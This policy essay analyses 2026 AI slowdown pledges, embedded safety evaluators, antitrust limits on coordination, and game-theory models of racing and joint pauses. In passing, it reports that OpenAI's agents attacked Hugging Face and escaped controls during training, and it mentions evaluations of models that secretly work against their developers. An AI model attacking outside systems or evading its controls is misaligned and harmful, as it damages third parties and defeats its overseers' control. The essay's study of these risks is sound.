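Anthropic's evaluators arrived first. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The six cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model design. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about model design because evaluators may also work for its competitors. Even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the six are doing.

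METR may publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them and can require METR to remove information only in narrow categories defined in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR can then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified. These terms took some negotiation, as Reuters had reported days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish.

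By late November METR had already used this freedom. It reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed staff, and published its estimate of how fast the company was improving its models. A pledge to slow down means little unless someone can measure that speed, and chip counts or satellite pictures could not have produced the estimate.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms in detail:

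| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; conversations with staff need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof before publication |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run, a narrower task than METR had proposed |
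| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's own researchers |

Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose good evaluators and that the agreements may well satisfy the White House accord, but he argues that the agreements fall far short of Altman's promise. The evaluators come for short periods, cannot read the company's internal Slack messages and can talk only to certain staff. None of them is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also accused it of retreating from the pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled asking colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" after seeing auditors bargain over small improvements in access.

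Altman did not define "employee-like access" in his September promise, so nobody can prove that OpenAI has broken it. OpenAI described the agreements as a first phase and plans a longer assessment by Transluce in early 2027. If the later agreements are broader, the criticism will be much weaker.

Anthropic's arrangement has limits too. The company compared METR's team to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that banks get whole teams with decades of experience. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic and OpenAI also pick their own evaluators, whereas a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom than METR. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical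 and biological weapons chapter of one of Anthropic's risk reports, needs approval before it publishes.

METR now works inside both companies. It could in principle become the shared reviewer that a well-designed escape clause would need, telling each company whether the other was keeping its pledge without revealing secrets. Its current agreements do not give it that role, and it has too little access at OpenAI to perform it.

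### Why the companies did not sign an agreement

Amodei and Altman say they want much the same thing, but American competition law gives them a strong reason not to sign a contract to slow down together. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to delay their next models, a court could treat this as an agreement to limit output, which is one of the things the law is meant to prevent. Customers who lost money could sue for three times their loss.

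A safety motive might not protect the pledges from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was harmful, because Congress had already decided in favour of it. In 1969 the Justice Department sued American carmakers for conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and the carmakers settled. Slowing AI development for safety has a better justification than holding back cleaner cars, but the case shows that an agreement not to race in research can also break the law.

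The Sherman Act does not punish companies merely for doing the same thing. In *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954), several film distributors each refused to supply new films to a cinema near Baltimore. The Supreme Court held that similar behaviour did not by itself prove an agreement. Anthropic can therefore delay a model because it thinks a delay is wise, and OpenAI can do the same after reading about Anthropic's decision.

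The antitrust risk grows when one company publicly tells another what it would do in return. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent the same demands to eight distributors in a letter that named all of them. The Supreme Court held that the distributors could form an unlawful conspiracy by knowingly accepting an invitation to act together, even without a formal agreement. The Federal Trade Commission can act even against an invitation that nobody accepts. It brought such a case in 2006 against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, after its chief executive used a call with investors to explain how the company's only rival could end a price war, and Valassis settled.

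A conditional pledge therefore has a legal disadvantage. "We will delay for as long as OpenAI does" looks more like an offer to a rival than "We will delay our next model for six weeks", which is one company's decision. Yet the conditional pledge would be better in a repeated game, because the rival would know exactly how to keep the restraint going. The cases on invitations to collude mostly concern prices, so it is uncertain how a court would treat an invitation to train AI more slowly. Altman's promise to match Anthropic's evaluators was probably legally safe, since admitting evaluators does not limit what either company sells. A same-day promise to match a training delay would have been riskier. A shared evaluator would also have to be careful, because rivals can form an unlawful agreement by passing plans through a third party.

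However, companies may generally lobby together for a law, even one that restricts competition. Amodei's request for a compulsory waiting period avoids the problem because companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with each other.

#### Whether to grant an exemption

Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Congress could exempt safety agreements between AI developers from competition law. The Defense Production Act of 1950 already allows the government to sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, and gives the participants a defence against competition lawsuits. The government used this power during the Covid-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies, but it is uncertain whether an AI slowdown would qualify.

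The case for an exemption is that separate pledges can't establish a shared definition of a frontier model, a shared threshold or a shared waiting period, and developers can't agree on these if discussing them might expose the companies to a lawsuit. OpenAI's plan needs an exemption more than Anthropic's does, because it depends on standards that the companies would agree on among themselves.

The case against an antitrust exemption is that the largest developers could use safety meetings to divide the market or keep newcomers out, and the public would find it hard to tell whether a delay was for safety or profit. Many safety agreements may also be lawful already. Courts usually weigh the benefits of technical standards against the harm to competition, and a company can ask the Justice Department for its view beforehand. Limiting the exemption to published rules and having officials at the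 meetings would address part of the objection. If Congress passed Amodei's waiting period, the companies would not need an exemption for it.

### What each pledge costs and who can check it

| Pledge | Cost to the company | Who can check | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Two weeks of some training | Mainly OpenAI | Ended in August |
| OpenAI's September pause | Work on its most capable models | Mainly OpenAI | OpenAI's confidence in its safeguards |
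| Anthropic's pretraining delay | At least six weeks, partly recovered | METR's team, probably | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Small at present | METR's team, probably | A change of company policy |
| Anthropic's release pause | Lost or delayed sales | Customers | Better detection of misuse |
| Embedded evaluators | Possible leaks and embarrassing findings | Anyone who reads their reports | Expiry or cancellation of the agreement |

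Unlike the companies' earlier escape clauses, none of these pledges formally depends on what a rival does. A competitor who ignores them therefore gives neither company formal grounds to abandon its own pledge. But each company decides for itself when its pause should end, so it has little need for such grounds.

The pretraining delay is the biggest sacrifice among Anthropic's steps and the hardest for the public to see. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. A rival watching the power supply of Anthropic's data centres would learn little more. METR's staff could probably confirm the dates, but the six-week promise may be over before they publish.

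There is some independent reason to believe the delay happened. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October, Anthropic told investors that it had recently put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month". A company that lies in a prospectus faces legal penalties, so this is a modest case of tied hands. It is not evidence that Anthropic would delay again. By the time of Amodei's essay, Anthropic had also lost several weeks to the delay, which it could not get back.

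The delay follows some of Osgood's rules for an opening gesture. It is small, Anthropic began it without waiting for anyone, and Amodei said he hoped others would find the example useful. But he explained it publicly only after it had begun, so rivals could not compare his words with what he did next. His promise to extend the delay if necessary will be a better test, because outsiders now know that Anthropic expects to start in January.

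### Motives and the companies' replies

Critics say that Anthropic profits from looking careful. It listed its shares on 19 November in a record offering that raised $81 billion, and published the second essay eleven days later. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent the day the essay appeared. If investors reward a delay, it is not a costly signal, because a company that intended to race would be just as willing to announce one. But the rise is poor evidence that investors rewarded the delay. Tech Trenches notes that a major index was adding Anthropic at the close of trading that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares regardless of the essay.

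The same blog complains that Anthropic kept releasing products on schedule, including new models on 22 September and 9 November. In June Anthropic had made a slowdown pledge that applied only if every rival did the same, and the blog had said this pledge "never has to be kept". The November version dropped the condition about rivals but left Anthropic to decide when it was satisfied.

Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for safety. In October he wrote that it had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost much of a lead of several months. That would be a much larger sacrifice than six weeks, but the estimate is his own. He also argues that Anthropic's example influences other companies through recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned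 down, and those companies then take more interest in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this happens but considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate. In his view, a company that stays at the front to set an example also pushes everyone else to go faster.

The suspicion that AI developers' safety warnings serve their own interests predates the 2026 pledges. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it scared officials into writing rules that suited it. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) thought the company's leaders sincerely believed in the danger. Both could be partly right, since a sincere company can still benefit from the rules it proposes.

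Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, made a similar charge after the November essay. He argued that only established companies can afford the lawyers that frontier rules require, so they would write the rules and shut out everyone else. He also complained that Amodei had given no thought to who would control the regulator. His first point is stronger against audits and paperwork than against the waiting period, which delays whichever company has the most advanced model and gives those behind it time to catch up. Amodei has also opposed letting a federal law shield AI companies from lawsuits or stop states from passing stricter rules, though one might expect an established company to want both. OpenAI's leaders answered the general worry by saying they wanted many companies to succeed, not a race with one winner.

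Another objection to OpenAI's pauses is that the company had little choice. Its agents had attacked another business and escaped controls during training. Any company might stop in those circumstances to avoid lawsuits and further damage, even if it had no rivals and no interest in pacing. The pauses still delayed OpenAI, but a rival can learn little from them about whether the company would hold back when nothing had gone wrong. Anthropic's delay is better evidence on this point if Amodei is right that no incident prompted it, although Anthropic had milder incidents earlier in the year.

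Amodei argues that only a law, not such voluntary steps, can make every company comply, including those that have promised nothing.

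## Whether AI restraint can bring in those who have not joined

An American law could bind Google, Meta and xAI, but not a developer in China. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that Chinese models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind the American frontier. How far the leaders can slow down if China does not depends partly on how soon a follower would catch up with a leader that has stopped.

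### How soon a follower catches up

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries developing AI, one six months ahead of the other. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge the leader has already produced. Diffusion is faster when the follower is further behind, because it has more to learn.

Suppose the follower is 30 points behind on some scale of capability and gains 1 point a month from its own research and 4 from diffusion. If the leader keeps the same pace, the follower reaches the leader's present level in six months. If the leader halts, the gap shrinks, and diffusion shrinks with it. With 15 points left to close, the follower gets only 2 points a month from diffusion and 3 altogether. Towards the end it has almost nothing left to copy, so it needs about 12 months to draw level. The general formula is

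catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / f

where u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from research when the leader halts, and f is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. In the example, u is 4 and f is 4/30.

Gan took the six-month and 12-month figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the full model, where AI also speeds up research, these imply that 81 per cent of the follower's progress initially comes from diffusion, though nobody has measured that share. By the simpler formula, the share would be 94 per cent with a four-month lead and 58 per cent with an eight-month lead.

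The leader can slow down without stopping completely. It stays ahead as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, which in Gan's calibration takes less than 1 per cent of the leader's computing power instead of the usual 50. But at that minimum speed its lead eventually shrinks to almost nothing, leaving it no time to respond to a surprise.

A country that slows down alone can also make the world more dangerous. When both countries race, Gan's scenario ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time. If the leader pauses for 12 months and works on safety, the risk falls to 29 per cent, but if a rule caps the leader's monthly risk, it rises to 97 per cent. The cap slows the leader late, when models are most capable, and lets a less careful follower catch up. All these figures assume that the first country to finish somehow ends the danger from the other. If it doesn't,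 the 12-month pause lowers the risk only from 99 to 94 per cent.

### Why a joint pause might not last

Suppose both countries pause for 36 months, during which they stop improving their models but keep adding computing power, which Gan assumes doubles every six months. Gan also assumes research speed doubles when computing power quadruples, so each country's research capacity doubles every year. A follower that secretly breaks the pause after a year has twice the capacity it had at the start and catches up in 8.6 months instead of 12. If it waits two years, it catches up in 5.7 months. The leader then has less time to respond, even though its visible lead has not changed.

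Gan then asks whether monitoring could deter such a breach. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it advances while the other stays paused. If the other side discovers the breach in time, it restarts, and both get 1.0. Cheating breaks even with pausing when the chance of being caught in time is 32 per cent, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. A shorter window requires more intensive monitoring to keep that chance at 32 per cent, but neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating.

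| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Most each country will pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.50 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.50 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.50 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 1.50 |

The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, after which cooperation no longer pays for its own monitoring. Two changes extend it:

- If both countries also do the same amount of safety research and can verify it, cooperation becomes safer and more valuable, and it holds to month 25.5.
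- If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation holds to month 31.8. After that, too little of the pause is left for a breach to succeed before the planned restart.

If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries cannot cooperate even at the start. Slow reactions matter too, because a leader that needs two months to restart its programme can rely on the pause only until month 10.9.

Near-equal rivals have a harder time pausing together. In Gan's model, a follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, which is too fast for any joint pause at the original monitoring cost. At half that cost, a pause could begin. The model's players are countries, but the result is discouraging for American companies, which Amodei says are rarely more than a few months apart.

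Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost behind these months and based the calibration on the AI Futures Project's judgements, so they are not forecasts. Gan acknowledges that there is no evidence to guide the values placed on survival and control. Gan also assumes that a follower wins something decisive by passing the paused leader. In the same calibration, however, the leader would still reach the final level of capability first, at month 39.6, after its scheduled restart, so the follower gains nothing decisive by cheating if only finishing first matters.

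The game also leaves out the security risks of monitoring, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. A 32 per cent chance of detection makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a government that cheated anyway would still go undetected about two times in three.

The window shrinks whenever computing power keeps growing during a pause, so this result depends less on the chosen numbers. The shrinking window is also a problem for parallel commitments, which lack the shared monitoring that Gan's two countries agree to pay for. Without any monitoring, the two countries' game is a prisoner's dilemma.

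### An earlier model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models safety and leaves out time and copying. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI causes no disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The teams also differ in enmity, which is 0 if a team would be as happy for a rival to win safely as to win itself, and 1 if it would consider a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

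When two teams know each other's capability, the highest safety level the leader can maintain equals its lead divided by the enmity between them. If its lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.8, that level is 0.25. If the leader chose a higher level, the other team would prefer to cut its own safety and win. If enmity falls to 0.4, the leader can raise safety to 0.5, and the chance of disaster falls from 75 to 50 per cent.

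Extra teams, extra enmity and, more surprisingly, extra information can all increase the danger. Information can do so because a team that knows its rival is close behind cuts more corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024), whose work Gan discusses, also study how uncertainty about capabilities affects risk. A close race is dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model because the leader gives up safety, and in Gan's because the leader has little time to respond. Neither model explains how a rival that has refused to cooperate might change its mind.

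### What the other American companies did

The leaders of Google and xAI voiced support for Amodei's September essay within 24 hours, according to Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. However, the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* reports firm promises only from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Some senior people at Google had already asked for tools to slow AI research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer and its head of AI safety and alignment among the July letter's signatories. But another signatory from Google, Danny Sawyer, called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and thought it might do more harm than good. He signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

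Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Google says the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding ability. In September Logan Kilpatrick, a manager at Google, said the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", which is what Amodei wants to slow. The releases show that Google did not match Anthropic's release pause. They are weaker evidence about the pace of Google's training, because a model released in November started training earlier, and Anthropic itself released a model that month.

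Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, published an essay on 22 November warning that people could lose control of AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him as writing, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." He urged researchers to leave the "default path". VOA's account mentions no change to Meta's own plans. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI had signed the White House accord in September, but the accord sets no limit on speed.

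Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejected the call to slow down, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, which points out that fewer new models would mean fewer orders for his chips. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a few powerful companies from one country would set the standards and speed limits for everyone. Poorer countries make a similar complaint about supplier groups. A slowdown that gave outsiders a say in the rules might answer Gomez's objection.

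### What Washington and Beijing did

The Trump administration has refused to slow AI down. In Shenzhen in November, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. He sounded a little more flexible afterwards. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that Trump said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but none that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. He also said that "whoever wins SI wins", using the administration's term for AI, "super intelligence". A government that believes this has the incentives of a player in a prisoner's dilemma or, worse, in a contest that one breach could decide.

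The two countries have nevertheless begun to talk. When Xi visited Washington in September, they agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The next exchange was due by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official announcements, which are nearly identical, but the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and Beijing calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

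Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the US and China to use the dialogue to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and to warn each other promptly about serious incidents. Neither would require anyone to train models more slowly.

Trump and Xi met again for an hour on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this. In a more general account from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said the countries should work together to prevent security risks and "ensure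 that AI remains under human control".

Two years earlier, on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi had met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement covered only that decision, but both governments included it in their published accounts of the meeting. The Shenzhen agreement seems to cover far more, but the main evidence for it is Bessent's word.

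Both commitments are probably sincere, since neither country gains much by letting a machine start a war. But a rival can hardly check how much an officer relies on software, and neither commitment limits how capable the software may become. Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and said of the AI race, "We must stay ahead."

Amodei's September essay ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty, as the Los Angeles Times reports:

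1. Ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons.
2. Test models for dangerous abilities before release, perhaps through a global standards body.
3. Set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.
4. Substantially limit the whole pace of development, or pause it.

The Shenzhen agreement resembles the easiest of these, and the dialogue could help lead to joint testing. Neither government has publicly accepted a speed limit. Chinese developers have also been slow to carry out the Seoul commitments.

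### Less fear of the leader

A follower may be racing because it fears what the leader would do with a large advantage. If so, the leader could reduce that fear by slowing down, much as lower enmity allows more safety in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

Restraint might spread among American AI companies. Martin describes them as caught in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. But companies that would slow down once they trusted each other are in an assurance game, and visible restraint by one could bring in the rest. Their leaders' statements fit this reading, but a company that hoped its rivals would slow down first could say the same things.

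China has less reason to feel reassured. A six-week delay by one company leaves the United States ahead. Beijing also watches the American government, and on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Amodei argues that slowing self-improvement from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. That makes a slowdown easier for Americans to accept, but it also means a slowdown would do little to reassure a frightened rival.

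Companies and countries also have motives other than fear. Chinese companies want customers, and they could treat an American delay as a chance to catch up. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* acknowledges that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems. They would have that stake even if they trusted each other completely.

### Less to copy

If followers depend on what leaders produce, a slowdown by the leaders also slows the followers. In Gan's model, the follower takes 12 months to catch up. Halving the rate of diffusion raises that to 14.9 months, while slowing the follower's own research by a quarter raises it to only 13.5.

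Anthropic's training delay and release pause would both reduce copying of its models. According to Freedom Bunker, the company is using the delay partly to protect its model weights from theft. The pause would also limit copying because outsiders cannot study the answers of an unreleased model.

But every leading developer would have to hold back. If Anthropic stops and Google doesn't, a follower can learn from Google instead. Developers that publish open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, give followers even more to learn from. Many of the best-known open-weight models now come from China, so American restraint would not stop Chinese developers from learning from each other.

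This route can slow a non-participant but gives it no reason to join. A follower that finds less to copy might invest more in its own research, a response that Gan's model leaves out. That investment would make a later joint pause harder to keep. In one variation of the model, the follower starts at the same speed but gets only 41 per cent of its progress from diffusion, and cooperation lasts until month 2.5 instead of 18.9.

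### Chips and market access

Governments that control something a non-participant needs could make access to it depend on restraint. Trade and technology helped bring China and India into nuclear supplier rules, and advanced chips are the obvious equivalent for AI.

The United States has considerable power over the supply of advanced chips. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Nvidia's second-tier H200 is the most advanced chip that China can buy, and it needs a licence. The November restrictions also cover foreign data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Scher and Thiergart argue that concentrating chips through export controls reduces the number of governments that must take part in verification. They add that if controls and very strong security preserved the American lead, the United States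 might manage without an international agreement, at least for a while.

Export controls could also make a joint pause last longer. In Gan's model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, while the original follower, with far less, needs 12. But it is hard to get the pause in the first place. Bessent presents the controls as a way to stay ahead, not as something Washington would relax if China slowed down. If China expects the same restrictions whatever it does, the controls give it no reason to hold back and a strong reason to make its own chips.

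This may already be happening. Bessent said China was ordering few H200s as it tried to build its own supply, although he thought it was "probably many years behind". He has an obvious interest in saying that the controls work. But if he is right about the orders, offering more H200s would do little to persuade China to show restraint. Chip restrictions also put other cooperation at risk. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts saw the new curbs as one of several tests of the fragile improvement in relations.

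Inside the United States, investors resist a slowdown. Martin notes that AI shares fell in the week after Amodei's September essay. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute suggests that governments could hold AI companies responsible for the risks they create, or limit the electricity and water that data centres use. Either measure could apply to Google, Meta and xAI without their consent, but only if a government were willing to impose it, and Trump has promised the opposite.

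### Shared evidence of danger

Non-participants might also slow down because they come to fear their own AI. In Gan's example, a country that advances alone faces a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe and expects a payoff of 3.2. If both governments believed the chance was above 34 per cent, that payoff would fall below the 2.5 each gets from pausing together. Neither would then want to break a joint pause, even if it could do so undetected. Each would still rather race than pause alone, so the prisoner's dilemma would become an assurance game.

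Of the four routes, this one has the most visible results so far. The main reasons Martin gives for the attention to the September warnings include the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and evidence that people had tried to use Claude for research that could help make biological weapons. Dawn Song, a Berkeley professor who also works at Meta, signed the July letter partly because tests had shown that AI agents could find and exploit real software flaws. Washington and Beijing agreed on their incident channel two months after the Hugging Face attack. The timing fits the argument, though the governments may have wanted an agreement anyway for diplomatic reasons.

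Fear of AI can also lead people to support racing instead of restraint. Bessent said that "any SI-based attack that you see" came from Chinese models, and that the best defence was for American companies to stay at the frontier. His claim overlooks the attack by OpenAI's agents, but other governments could reason the same way. If each government believes that only the other's models are dangerous, more evidence of danger will make both race harder.

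In Gan's model, a two-sided race looks so deadly under the AI Futures Project's high estimates of risk that the leader would rather remain paused than restart after discovering a breach. The follower knows this, so the threat of retaliation no longer deters it. Cooperation becomes possible only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race more survivable, and it ends at month 10.4. With a much lower estimate of risk, cooperation is worth so little that it barely justifies any monitoring. Evidence would therefore help most if it convinced each government that its *own* secret advance was dangerous.

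A follower may also suspect that the leader is exaggerating the danger to keep others behind. Sharing detailed test results could address that suspicion, but it would also reveal how close the race is, which in Armstrong and colleagues' model makes teams take fewer safety precautions. Accident reports reveal less. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, speaking to VOA about military AI, expected fatal mistakes to happen repeatedly "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider".

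The testing methods that Bessent expects the two countries to exchange might provide evidence sooner. Chinese officials would probably believe their own experts' findings of danger in a Chinese model more readily than a warning from an American company.
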